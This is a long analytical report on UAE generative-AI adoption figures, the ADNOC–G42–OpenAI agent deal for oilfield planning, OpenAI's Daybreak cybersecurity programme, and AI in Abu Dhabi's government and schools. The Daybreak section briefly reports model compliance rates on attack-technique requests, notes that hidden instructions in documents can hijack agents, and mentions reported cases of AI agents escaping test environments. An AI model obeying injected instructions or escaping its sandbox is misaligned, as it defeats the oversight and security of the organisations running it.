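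A newer figure was available by the time Altman spoke. The UAE reached 73.3% in the second quarter, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026) and Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). Ifeng's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 70.1% for that quarter too. This is probably a mistake, because the UAE's lead over Singapore would have shrunk if the UAE had stayed at 70.1%, and Jassem's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026) reports that it grew.

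| Share of people aged 15 to 64 using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The UAE has led throughout these eighteen months, though at first by less than one percentage point. The figures don't go back to ChatGPT's launch in 2022, so they don't show whether the UAE was ahead from the start.

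### How Microsoft estimates the figure

Microsoft did not survey people in the UAE. It estimated the figure from data that Windows computers send to the company, using a method described by Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*:

1. Microsoft finds what share of its users visit AI services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of computer use a month, and those who have chosen not to share their data. For countries where unusually few people share data, it mixes in the world average.
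2. It multiplies this share by an estimate of how many people of working age have a computer or tablet.
3. It estimates the number of people using AI on phones. For this it assumes that the balance between phones and computers is the same for AI as for the web in general.
4. It adds the two groups and subtracts an estimate of the people who belong to both.

The last step probably makes the result too high. Microsoft assumes that using AI on a computer makes a person no more likely to use it on a phone. Suppose 45% of people use AI on a computer and 45% on a phone. Under Microsoft's assumption, about 70% use it on at least one, but if they were all the same people, the true figure would be 45%. Misra and colleagues expect the overestimate to be slight, but this example shows that it could be large.

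The second step could also inflate the UAE's figure. The formula gives the maximum value to countries with the most computers per person, which in effect assumes that everyone of working age there has a computer. Microsoft doesn't publish the UAE's value. If it is near the maximum, it fits office workers in Dubai much better than the country's many migrant labourers, some of whom may have only a phone.

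These problems affect the UAE's percentage more than its rank, because Microsoft uses the same method everywhere. Even if the UAE's true figure were 45%, it would still be well above the uncorrected American figure.

National wealth explains only part of the UAE's lead. Misra and colleagues found that richer countries generally use more AI, but that most fall between 25% and 45%, with the UAE and Singapore as outliers. In the first half of 2025, Saudi Arabia was at 23.7% and Kuwait at 17.7%, far below the UAE. Government policy and the UAE's large population of foreign professionals may also have helped.

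### What the adoption figures leave out

Microsoft counts anyone who has used a generative AI product during the period, so a student who asked ChatGPT one question counts as much as an engineer who uses agents all day. The figure also doesn't show whether the answers were right or the work improved.

The figure also doesn't measure use at work. The Middle East AI News headline *UAE leads the world in AI adoption with 70% workplace usage* misdescribes it, since "working-age" refers only to age. The people counted may be using AI at home, at university or while looking for a job.

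Many UAE businesses appear to use AI lightly, judging by what they spend. The typical UAE business that paid for an AI tool spent 268 dirhams (about $73) a month on it in the third quarter of 2026, according to IT Business Net's *The UAE’s AI Adoption Is a World Record* (2026). That would buy three or four ordinary subscriptions. But the largest customers can spend far more. ADNOC's ENERGYai contract costs about $113 million a year, as much as roughly 130,000 businesses would spend at the typical rate.

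The UAE also ranks high on other measures, though not always first. Combs (2026), in *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows*, reports that a comparison of eight countries placed it among the leaders in AI agent use. Agent use is closer to what ADNOC is planning than a count of people who have tried a chatbot, but eight countries are too few for a world ranking. About 67% of people in the UAE trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption*. Trust may help explain why people use AI, but it doesn't measure how well they use it.

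Rankings depend heavily on the method. Misra and colleagues point out that an older World Bank ranking, which counted ChatGPT visits per internet user, put very small countries such as Brunei and Suriname at the top. In a small population, a few heavy users can raise the average a lot.

Altman's claim is therefore well supported if "adoption" means the share of people who use AI at all. There is much less evidence that the UAE gets more out of AI than other countries do.

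### Altman's interests and his earlier praise

Altman was praising a customer: his company had just signed agreements in Abu Dhabi, and MGX, the emirate's AI investor, owns part of OpenAI. In June 2026 he had planned to visit Mubadala, G42, MGX and ADNOC, but called off the trip while OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman calls off Abu Dhabi visit* (2026). By the end of his November visit, three of the four had signed agreements with OpenAI, with G42 signing through its subsidiary.

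Microsoft also has an interest here, because it owns large stakes in both OpenAI and G42 and sells AI products in the UAE. Its adoption figures may still be right, but its interest is a reason to want similar results from someone with less to gain.

Altman has praised the UAE for years, often while doing business there. In February 2024 he said the UAE could lead the creation of a global AI watchdog, according to The Circuit's *Sam Altman* (2024). At the time, he was trying to raise trillions of dollars for chips and had reportedly approached Emirati investors, among others.

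In September 2025 Altman met the UAE President in Abu Dhabi and commended the country's AI vision and global partnerships, according to the host's summary, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO* (2025), which doesn't quote him. Abu Dhabi's AI university, named after the President, had given Altman its first honorary doctorate, according to the same notice. In October 2025 he appeared with G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and both urged governments to act quickly to make AI available to everyone, according to Gulf News' *Sam Altman and Peng Xiao say the real AI divide is about access, not algorithms*.

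His November remark went further than the official summary from 2025 because it ranked the UAE above every other country. But he has also praised another host for adopting AI. In India in February 2026, he emphasised the country's significant use of AI and its position as the world's largest democracy, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). India had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, about nine times the population of the UAE.

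## What ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI agreed to build

ADNOC intends to use OpenAI's agents first to plan oil and gas fields, and then to connect its production, refining, sales and trading. The agreement also covers cybersecurity and staff training. ADNOC has described the first two uses in some detail but has said hardly anything about the training.

### What each party supplies

ADNOC calls the first use "field master planning", which means planning a whole field as one system. The Culled Criterion's *ADNOC Deploys OpenAI Frontier at ADIPEC* (2026), an AI-assisted article that draws on company statements, contrasts this with planning one reservoir at a time. An Abu Dhabi field can have several stacked oil-bearing layers that share pipelines and processing plants, so the best plan for one layer can be a poor plan for the field. ADNOC will give the agents decades of records on these stacked reservoirs,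 along with data on thousands of wells and hundreds of surface facilities, according to EconoTimes' *ADNOC Signs OpenAI Frontier Deal With G42, Gulf News Reports* (2026).

The second use is to value crude oil while it is still underground. Agents would continuously forecast supply, demand, prices and profit margins. They would then work out how a decision at one stage, such as pumping more from a field, would affect refining, transport and sales. ADNOC hopes this will bring "greater value from reservoir to market", as Webindia123 quotes the company.

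OpenAI supplies the models, the Frontier platform and access to its security programme, and G42 supplies the computers in the UAE. ADNOC supplies the data, the experts and presumably its existing engineering software.

Stanciuc mentions training for ADNOC employees but gives no numbers or course content. EconoTimes reports that more than 40,000 ADNOC employees already have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for organisations. Knowing how to use a chatbot does little to prepare someone to find one bad assumption in a long engineering plan. Field planners would learn more from practising on plans with known mistakes.

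ADNOC says its experts "will retain oversight of consequential decisions". This is weaker than promising that a named person must approve each one. Such decisions ought to include the well locations, safe pressure limits and budget in a field plan, and any large commitment to deliver oil in trading.

Other approvals still apply, whatever the agents do. ADNOC's board approves its five-year spending plan, as mohamedbinzayed.ae reported in 2025. Foreign companies own shares in many of the fields and have a say in their development. In May 2025, ADNOC agreed with ExxonMobil and Japan's INPEX on a plan to develop the Upper Zakum offshore field, according to Oil Review Middle East's *ADNOC strengthens partnerships with US energy majors*.

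### How engineers plan a field

A field development plan sets out how a company will drill, equip and produce a field, with the costs and expected returns. The work usually has five steps:

1. Geologists build a model of the rock. They combine seismic images with measurements from wells and divide the underground volume into a grid, often with millions of cells. For each cell they estimate how much oil the rock holds and how easily fluid can pass through it.
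2. Reservoir engineers simulate how oil, gas and water will move through the grid over several decades. In the simplest case, the flow between two cells follows Darcy's law, q = kAΔp/(μL). Here k is the permeability of the rock, A the area the fluid passes through, Δp the difference in pressure, μ the thickness of the fluid and L the distance. If the field is already producing, engineers adjust the model until it reproduces the field's past output.
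3. They choose the number, position and order of the wells. Each well lowers the pressure around it, so the best place for one depends on where the others are. Choosing ten locations from 200 possible ones gives about 22 quadrillion combinations.
4. Facilities engineers design the pipelines, pumps and processing plants. If the plant can handle only a certain amount of water, some wells may have to produce less, and the reservoir engineers have to run the simulation again.
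5. Economists estimate the costs and returns at several oil prices, for both good and bad geology.

Much of the delay comes from going back and forth between these steps. The teams often use different software, and a change in the equipment can send everyone back to the second step.

Uncertainty about the rock adds work. Wells touch only a tiny part of a reservoir, and many models can fit the same measurements, so careful planners test each layout on a set of models. For a planning contest set up in 2018, the Dutch research institute TNO and its partners gave competitors 50 versions of an invented field called Olympus.

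Suppose one simulation takes four hours, and engineers want to test 200 well layouts on 50 versions of the geology. They would need 10,000 runs, or 40,000 hours of computing, for a single round of planning. That would take more than four and a half years on one machine, or about 17 days on a hundred.

### Whether a complete plan could take hours

ADNOC says its system could produce a complete development plan in hours instead of months, Stanciuc reports. The company has not named a field on which it tested this, or said when it starts measuring the time. Hours are believable for a first full draft if engineers already have clean data and a finished model of the rock, but not if the time includes collecting the data and getting the plan approved.

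| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Rock model | Tracing layers and faults, finding errors in records | Drilling test wells, laboratory work on rock samples |
| Flow simulation | Setting up runs, replacing many of them with fast approximations | Full simulation of the most promising layouts |
| Well placement | Searching through thousands of layouts | Checking that a rig can drill the wells safely |
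| Equipment | Drafting designs and rough costs | Contractors' prices and delivery dates |
| Approval | Writing documents and answering questions | Checks by partners, decisions by the board |

ADNOC already has some experience with the work in the first row, through ENERGYai. According to JPT, that system draws on OSDU, an industry standard for storing underground data. Equinor reported that in 2025 AI let it interpret seismic data about ten times faster. At that rate, three months of interpretation would still take about nine days rather than hours.

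Simulation offers larger time savings. Engineers can train a neural network on a normal simulator's results, then use it to predict what the simulator would calculate. Haoyu Tang and Louis Durlofsky of Stanford University tried this in a 2024 study of well placement. Their network's median error was 1–2% for pressure and for how much of each fluid the rock held. Using it, they found well layouts about as good as those from ordinary simulation, 36 times faster. At that rate, the 17 days in the calculation above would shrink to about 11 hours.

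However, Tang and Durlofsky used a two-dimensional reservoir with ten wells. ADNOC wants to plan stacked reservoirs with thousands of wells, where an approximation can fail in more ways. Engineers also have to run the slow, full simulator many times to train the network. They should then use it to check the winning layouts, because searching thousands of layouts tends to pick out the ones the network scores too high.

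The language model's role is mostly to coordinate. If a layout produces more water than the plant can handle, an agent can change the layout and rerun the simulation overnight. Teams spend much of a months-long plan waiting for one another, so this could save more time than faster calculation does.

Some of the remaining steps are slow for physical reasons. Drilling a test well can take weeks or months, and so can measuring how oil and water flow through a rock sample. An agent cannot replace the measurements, but it could help by working out which one would matter most to the decision, and a company might then skip the others.

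ADNOC made a similar claim in November 2025 about AiPSO, a production system it built with technology from the oilfield-services company SLB and the software company Cognite. Engineers could use it to diagnose and fix production problems in minutes rather than days, according to Gulf News' *ADNOC gets new AI platform, inks three robotics deals at ADIPEC 2025*. That claim is easier to test than one about field plans, because engineers can soon see whether a well has recovered.

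Faster planning also does little to shorten the years of construction that follow. The newly approved Ruwais Diyab gas project, for example, is due to start producing in 2029. If planning such a project took a day instead of six months, the gas would arrive six months earlier at best.

The better argument for speed is that engineers could compare far more plans and update them whenever a new well gave unexpected results. Al Jaber made roughly this point when he described AI as "making possible what was previously beyond reach". Equinor saved $12 million at Johan Sverdrup with a plan its experts had missed, which offers some support, though the sum is small for a field that cost billions to develop.

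### An invented example of two well layouts

Oil companies usually give their field planners one approved price forecast, so the planners may know little about what price the trading department expects for a particular type of crude. The following example, with an invented field and numbers, shows how this could lead to the wrong choice.

A company can afford only one of two layouts. Layout A costs $1.0 billion and produces 10 million barrels a year of light crude. Layout B reaches a deeper reservoir, costs $1.9 billion and produces 14 million barrels a year of heavier crude, which sells for $4 a barrel less. Both produce for ten years, with running costs of $10 a barrel and no taxes.

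Net present value is what a project is worth today after subtracting its costs. Money that arrives later counts for less, and the company discounts it by 10% a year:

NPV = −C + Σ q(p − g − c) / 1.1ᵗ, for years t = 1 to 10

C is the initial cost, q the yearly output, p the price of light crude, g the discount on the heavier crude (zero for layout A) and c the running cost per barrel. Because profit is the same every year, the sum equals 6.145 times one year's profit. At a light crude price of $70, layout B earns (70 − 4 − 10) × 14 million, or $784 million a year. Multiplying by 6.145 and subtracting the initial cost of $1.9 billion gives $2,917 million.

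| Price of light crude | Discount on heavier crude | Layout A, $ million | Layout B, $ million | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $4 | 2,687 | 2,917 | B |
| $50 | $4 | 1,458 | 1,197 | A |
| $70 | $8 | 2,687 | 2,573 | A |

The first two rows show an ordinary trade-off in field planning. Layout B has more oil but costs more, so it is the better choice only when the oil price is high. In the third row, the price of light crude has not changed, but the discount on heavier crude has doubled, and A is now worth $114 million more. A planner who looked only at the light crude price would still choose B. The better choice switches from B to A when the discount passes about $6.70.

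Traders and refiners know things that affect this discount, such as which refineries can process heavy crude and which are about to close for repairs. In Abu Dhabi, for example, ADNOC upgraded its Ruwais refinery to process up to 420,000 barrels a day of heavier crude, such as Upper Zakum, so that it could export more of its light Murban crude. A planner who ignored that upgrade could undervalue a field with heavier oil.

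An agent that connected the two departments could therefore change a decision worth over $100 million, even without predicting the discount exactly. It could show the engineers that the choice depends on whether the discount stays below $6.70, and they could ask the traders how likely that is over ten years.

Linking the two too closely is risky. Today's price gap is a poor guide to the gap in 2035, and a company can't move its wells when the market changes. Using one approved forecast also stops managers from choosing whichever prices favour their own project. ADNOC would probably do best to let the agents test many prices while its planners keep a fixed forecast for comparing projects.

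In the same example, if faster planning let layout B start six months earlier, its value would rise by roughly 5%, or $140 million. Choosing the right layout is worth about as much, so picking the wrong one to save time could cancel the whole gain.

### Daybreak Blue and the security of oil facilities

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving approved organisations AI models for cybersecurity. It has two levels of access, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue, the level in ADNOC's agreement, provides general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for defensive work. Security staff can use them to look for weaknesses in software, study malicious programs, respond to attacks and check that fixes work. Daybreak Red provides models specially trained to find and exploit weaknesses.

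OpenAI's filters block many requests that look like hacking, even when they come from defenders, so an ordinary customer can have trouble doing this work. Blue removes those filters, but the model still refuses most dangerous requests. When OpenAI tested its models with requests for advanced attack techniques, GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5% of the time normally and 2.0% with Blue access, while the specialised model in Red complied 95.0% of the time. ADNOC is therefore getting a better defensive assistant, and an employee who wanted to misuse it would gain little.

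Oil companies need such help because attackers have repeatedly hit the industry. In 2012, a program called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco. In 2017, attackers got into a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety system, which is meant to shut equipment down before it explodes. In 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to stop its main pipeline carrying fuel to the eastern United States for several days. American officials and many researchers linked the Shamoon attack to Iran, and the 2026 war gives ADNOC more reason to expect another attack.

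The new agents will add to the risk. If one system can read data about ADNOC's fields, refineries and trading positions, an attacker who takes it over could learn more than by breaking into any one department. Attackers can also hide instructions in a document that an agent will read.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) warns that many essential services run on old equipment and that AI-enabled attacks will become far more common within months. OpenAI benefits from this warning because it sells the defence, but attacks on American water systems that year support the claim. OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities help worth up to $1 million. Their teams used it to find and repair weaknesses while the water kept running, which is close to what an oil company would need. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access, but mainly for organisations with small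 security budgets, starting in the United States.

Finding software weaknesses is easier than repairing them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page reports 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects. The programme had produced 661 repairs, and the projects had accepted 458 of them. AI models can also struggle to repair a weakness completely without adding new bugs, according to research mentioned in CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*.

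Repairs are even harder in a refinery, where operators often cannot restart a control system while the plant is running and may have to wait for the next planned shutdown. A faulty repair could stop a pump or disable an alarm, so ADNOC would need to test repairs on a copy of the system first. In the meantime, it could isolate the vulnerable equipment from the rest of its network.

OpenAI advises customers to run this security work in closed environments, without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet. CyberScoop describes a string of cases in which AI agents escaped from their test environments, which supports this advice. OpenAI also recommends that people review important changes.

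ADNOC might use Daybreak Blue directly or through a security company. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE, among the companies that can build the models into their services. Under that arrangement, the security company keeps access to the model and reviews the findings with its customer. This would suit a customer with few specialists, but it would also give another outside company detailed knowledge of ADNOC's weaknesses.

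### Mistakes in safety-critical work

A mistake in a field plan can be dangerous as well as expensive. The gas at Abu Dhabi's Shah field, for example, is about 23% hydrogen sulphide, which is so toxic that a small leak can kill. If an agent underestimated the amount of hydrogen sulphide or the pressure in a reservoir, engineers might order pipes and valves that were too weak.

ADNOC's promise of expert oversight partly addresses the risk of mistakes in a plan. A plan also goes through detailed engineering before drilling starts, and the specialists who choose the steel for a pipe do their own calculations. Partners such as ExxonMobil can check the plan with their own models. These safeguards already exist because human planners also make mistakes.

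The checks work less well if the checkers all start from the agent's data. They also take time, and managers who have promised plans within hours may be tempted to shorten the checks. ADNOC could reduce this risk by having a second team use the original measurements to calculate the few numbers that safety depends on.

Neither of the two announced uses requires agents to control running equipment. The agents could recommend production changes for operators and existing control systems to carry out.

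### Dependence on OpenAI

ADNOC has other AI suppliers, including Microsoft, AIQ and SLB, which supplies part of AiPSO. In August 2026, ADNOC and SLB were preparing to use AI to help engineers manage drilling on 120 rigs, according to The National's *Adnoc and SLB to use AI to cut workload across 120 rigs* (2026). If OpenAI's service stopped, ADNOC could still drill wells and pump oil.

But the agents that connect these systems are harder to replace than any single system. Over several years, ADNOC's staff would teach the agents what the company's data mean, which checks to run and how its departments work together. If that knowledge existed only inside OpenAI's platform, ADNOC would have to repeat much of this work to move to a competitor, and OpenAI could take advantage of that to raise its prices.

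ADNOC can limit the problem at a fairly low cost. It could keep its definitions and finished plans outside the platform, in standard formats such as OSDU. It could also keep its own test cases and run them on other companies' models once a year. Even if it never switched, having a credible alternative would help it negotiate.

### Higher emissions from cheaper oil

If AI makes oil cheaper to extract, companies may extract more of it. ADNOC says AI has reduced emissions from its own operations, but most of the carbon dioxide from a barrel of oil, about 0.43 tonnes, is released when customers burn it.

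If the agents helped ADNOC produce 1% more oil than its pre-war 3.4 million barrels a day, burning the extra 34,000 barrels a day would release about 5.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Some of this oil would replace oil from other producers. In a 2014 study of the Keystone XL pipeline, Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus estimated that each extra barrel produced raises world consumption by about 0.6 barrels. On that estimate, the net increase in emissions would be 3.2 million tonnes a year, about six times the yearly saving that ADNOC credited to AI for 2022 and 2023.

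One reply is that ADNOC's oil is cleaner to produce than many competitors' oil. The Upper Zakum plan, for instance, includes power from the UAE's clean energy grid. Cleaner production does reduce emissions, but usually by tens of kilograms of carbon dioxide per barrel, while burning the oil emits 430 kilograms per barrel.

A better reply is that the agreement may not change how much ADNOC produces. ADNOC set its 2027 production target before the agreement, and in 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz limited its sales far more than costs did. Its costs are also among the lowest in the world, so most of its oil is profitable with or without AI. The effect could be larger over several decades if better field plans let ADNOC recover oil it would otherwise have left in the ground. Recovering more oil is one of the main purposes of a field plan, so the objection becomes stronger if the agents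 work well.

### Progress by December 2026

By early December 2026, ADNOC had given no roll-out date and did not appear to have named a first field or published a plan made with the new agents. Only a month had passed since the deal, and connecting the data alone could take much longer.

The Culled Criterion suggests judging the agreement by whether ADNOC spends its capital more efficiently and delivers the Ruwais Diyab gas on schedule. The gas schedule is a poor test because ADNOC has not linked that project to OpenAI's agents.

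A test on an older field would give an answer much sooner, provided the agents received only the data that engineers had when they planned the field. ADNOC would have to choose a field that little has been published about, because a model's training data may include accounts of a famous one. ADNOC should also record how long people spend preparing the data and correcting the plan, because those hours could be most of the work.

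## AI in Abu Dhabi's government services and in UAE education

The Abu Dhabi Government already had AI contracts with Microsoft, Oracle and companies in the G42 group when it started working with OpenAI. That work began in early 2026, according to a senior official cited in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026). OpenAI therefore joined about a year into a three-year programme, after other companies had supplied most of the technology.

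### What "AI-native" by 2027 means

The Abu Dhabi Government Digital Strategy 2025–2027 has AED 13 billion ($3.54 billion) for digital infrastructure, according to the Department of Government Enablement (2025), and aims to create the world's first fully "AI-native" government by 2027. The budget is about $1.2 billion a year and covers ordinary computing as well as AI.

The department's chairman, Ahmed Al Kuttab, described the aim as "seamlessly integrating AI across all government systems" (The National, 2025). The strategy's targets are to move all government systems to a sovereign cloud, automate 100% of processes and deploy more than 200 AI-driven solutions.

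A government could meet all three targets and still serve people badly, because none of them covers how long people wait or how many decisions are wrong. "Automating" a process might mean that software decides an application, or only that it forwards the form to the right desk.

The published counts of AI uses are also not very informative. The Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025) reported more than 100 in over 40 government bodies. In February 2026 the Department of Government Enablement (2026) still reported "more than 100", with a pipeline of more than 200. Both figures are minimums, so the actual number may have grown between the two reports.

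### What the TAMM app has achieved

Most residents encounter the programme through TAMM, the emirate's app for public services. By July 2026 it offered more than 1,150 public and private services. The department credits an earlier version, TAMM 3.0, with reducing offline visits by 90% and making more than 73% of transactions instant.

These are some of the few published results that matter directly to residents. The department did not say when the comparison starts or separate the effect of AI from that of putting services online, which can let a resident pay a fine instantly without any AI. The figures are therefore better evidence that Abu Dhabi can run digital services than that AI has improved them.

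TAMM 4.0 followed in October 2025. Its main addition was AutoGov, which renews licences, pays bills and books health appointments without the resident starting each task. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) called it "the world's first AI public servant". Much of what AutoGov does needs only a calendar and permission to make payments. A feature that checks photographs of documents makes more use of AI, because documents vary and the photographs can be poor.

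### The Microsoft, Oracle and Inception contracts

In March 2025 the department signed a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42, G42's cloud company, for a system that can process more than 11 million digital interactions a day. The system uses Microsoft's Azure cloud with added controls from G42. Sheikh Tahnoon attended the signing as chairman of Abu Dhabi's AI council. He also chairs G42, the supplier.

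Oracle and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a second system that October, working with Core42 and the consulting firm Deloitte, according to Nvidia. The system was already running in 25 government bodies with more than 15,000 daily users, according to Digital Watch's *Abu Dhabi deploys AI-first systems with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Its uses included staff management, procurement and financial reporting. The companies predicted that it would process more than three quarters of service queries instantly.

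The partnership with Inception in February 2026 covers two of the same areas. The procurement tools, with about 25 planned uses, register suppliers, handle repeat orders and help officials draft tenders. The staffing tools, with at least ten planned uses, match Emiratis to jobs and learn from data on who was hired and who stayed. If employers have tended to pass over certain applicants, the system could learn to stop suggesting them.

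The department calls its approach "domain rewiring", which means redesigning a whole area of work around AI instead of adding AI to each existing step. It has not explained how Inception's tools fit with Oracle's. Inception's tools may run on top of Oracle's records, or the government may be paying twice for some of the same functions.

The largest roll-out to individual employees came in July 2026. Abu Dhabi gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 26,000 more civil servants, bringing the total to 35,000, and made it the government's standard AI tool for office work, according to the Department of Government Enablement (2026). All the AI processing takes place in the UAE. At Microsoft's list price of $30 per user a month, 35,000 licences would cost $12.6 million a year, about 1% of the strategy's average annual budget.

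Britain has published more evidence on what civil servants gain from Copilot. In a three-month trial with 20,000 civil servants, reported by the Government Digital Service in 2025, users estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day. A smaller evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. Abu Dhabi could see larger gains because it is also redesigning the work, but the number of licences does not measure those gains.

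### Training government employees

In 2025 the Abu Dhabi Media Office reported that over 95% of the government's 30,000-plus employees had completed "comprehensive AI training". That October the government announced further training with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle University and Core42, according to Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi partners with global tech leaders to support major AI training* (2025). Mid-East.info's *Abu Dhabi Partners with Global Tech Leaders to Support Major AI Training* (2025) reported that the companies would train more than 20,000 employees.

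A year later the government announced AiNative, a training programme for citizens, residents and government staff (The National, *Abu Dhabi launches major training programme to teach AI skills*, 2026). The plan again included 20,000 government employees, according to The National's *AI works best when everyone is able to use it* (2026). The deadline was the end of 2026, according to a Gulf News headline.

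If nearly everyone received comprehensive training in 2025, it is odd that 20,000 people needed more in 2026. The first round may have been a short introduction, or some people may be included in both announcements. Attendance is also a poor measure of skill, which the government could test by giving trainees cases with known errors.

On 23 and 24 November, more than 200 senior leaders from 46 government bodies built over 250 AI agents at an event run by the department, Aletihad reported. The government's target is more than 1,000 agents. If the agents built at the event count, they make up about a quarter of that target. The number still in use after six months would be a more useful figure.

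### AI as a school subject and OpenAI's offers to the UAE

In May 2025 the UAE announced that government schools would teach AI as a subject from kindergarten to the last year of school, starting that autumn. The course covers how AI works, data, practical uses and ethics, and the ministry assigned about 1,000 teachers to it. Most pupils in the UAE go to private schools, many of which follow British, American or Indian curricula, so not all pupils take the subject.

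OpenAI's products would be used to teach children subjects such as mathematics or Arabic, which is different from teaching them about AI. In January 2026 the UAE became one of the first eight members of Education for Countries, OpenAI's programme to bring its tools into schools and universities (OpenAI, 2026). The programme offers ChatGPT Edu (a version for educational institutions), training and research on learning. Teachers normally get access first, and high-school pupils get it through small pilots.

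OpenAI's data storage and inference services in the UAE also cover ChatGPT Edu, according to Middle East AI News and Cabral's *OpenAI rolls out free data residency service for business users* (2025).

In a May progress update, OpenAI (2026) gave figures for five of the eight members but none for the UAE. The figures were mostly about use. In Kazakhstan, 44,000 active educators sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about one each per day. More than 84,000 had completed training, about twice the number using the tool.

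MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI and G42 to develop UAE-specific version of ChatGPT* describes a version of ChatGPT, intended mainly for government use, that would handle Arabic dialects and follow local content rules. Better dialect support would be useful in an app such as TAMM. The content rules would raise a harder issue if schools used the same version, because pupils might not know which subjects the system avoided. The official statement on the November agreements does not mention a UAE version.

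### The story about free ChatGPT Plus

When OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, it said the UAE would become the first country "to enable ChatGPT nationwide". Several outlets took this to mean that every resident would get ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, for free. Waya Media reported that the UAE "is now offering" it to the entire population.

People Matters checked the claim against the official statement and found no such promise. The claim did have some basis. *OpenAI to provide ChatGPT Enterprise 'essentially at no cost'* (Combs, August 2025) reported that the UAE and OpenAI had negotiated briefly in May and that the talks might eventually lead to free subscriptions, but that they had reached no final deal. Also in August, the Guardian reported that Altman had discussed a similar idea with a British minister.

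The claim needed better evidence because free subscriptions would have been so expensive. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month, so subscriptions for about 11 million people would cost $2.6 billion a year at full price, about three quarters of Abu Dhabi's budget for its entire three-year digital strategy. OpenAI could have offered a large discount, but someone would still have had to pay for the computing. Neither OpenAI's education update of May 2026 nor the official statement in November mentioned free subscriptions.

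### The five-year agreement between Inception42 and OpenAI

Under the agreement of 2 November 2026, Inception42 and OpenAI will "jointly support AI adoption across government, enterprise and education in the UAE". The agreement lasts five years, so it should run until late 2031 if the term began at signing.

The partners have explained their work in only one of the three areas, business, where they will jointly build products for large UAE organisations. At a bank, for example, Inception42's consultants might study how staff handle loan applications and connect the bank's records, while OpenAI's engineers adapt the agents. Inception42 would be the natural choice to maintain the system afterwards. The partners have not announced customers, prices or a target number of organisations.

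The agreement could let Inception42 add OpenAI's models to the procurement and staffing tools it already supplies to Abu Dhabi's government. It could also help the two companies sell to the other emirates and the federal government. The published wording does not oblige any government body to buy.

The official statement devotes one word to education. Stanciuc reasonably took it to mean schools, but it could also mean universities or courses for adults. The statement does not name the federal education ministry or ADEK, the Abu Dhabi department that regulates the emirate's private schools, as a party. Inception42 and OpenAI can offer schools a product, but they can't decide what children learn or require a school to use it. A national roll-out would need at least one further decision by the education authorities.

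Those authorities would have to settle several matters that the agreement leaves open:

- whether pupils or only teachers will use the system, and from what age (OpenAI's terms require users to be at least 13);
- whether it will be an ordinary chatbot or a tutor that withholds answers;
- who can read pupils' conversations, and how long anyone keeps them;
- who pays, and whether private schools can take part;
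- how anyone will measure whether pupils learn more.

### What trials of AI in teaching have found

The best evidence suggests the second item on that list may matter most. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI on nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and some with only their books and notes. All then took an exam without AI.

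During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and those with the tutor version scored 127% higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as them. The ordinary chatbot had let pupils get answers without learning the method. The tutor version's hints removed most of the harm but did not produce a lasting gain.

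GPT-4 also got many of the problems wrong. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which removes one cause of confusion but makes copying more tempting.

Other trials had better results. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with active classroom teaching for 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student took one lesson in each form and learned, on average, more than twice as much with the tutor, in slightly less time. The researchers had designed the tutor carefully and tested the students straight after each lesson. University students who chose physics are also more likely to use a tutor well than the average 14-year-old.

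A World Bank trial in Nigeria took place in conditions closer to those of an ordinary school. Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned secondary pupils to a six-week after-school English programme, in which they used Microsoft Copilot with guidance from teachers. Their English improved by about 0.23 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil ahead of roughly 9% of the class. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of this gain may have come from the added time with a teacher.

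Google and the British education company Eedi tested a more cautious arrangement in 2025, with 165 pupils at five secondary schools in the UK. An AI model drafted the replies, and human tutors checked each one before the pupil saw it. The tutors approved 76% of the drafts with little or no editing. Pupils with this help solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for those with human tutors alone. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and was run partly by the company that made the model.

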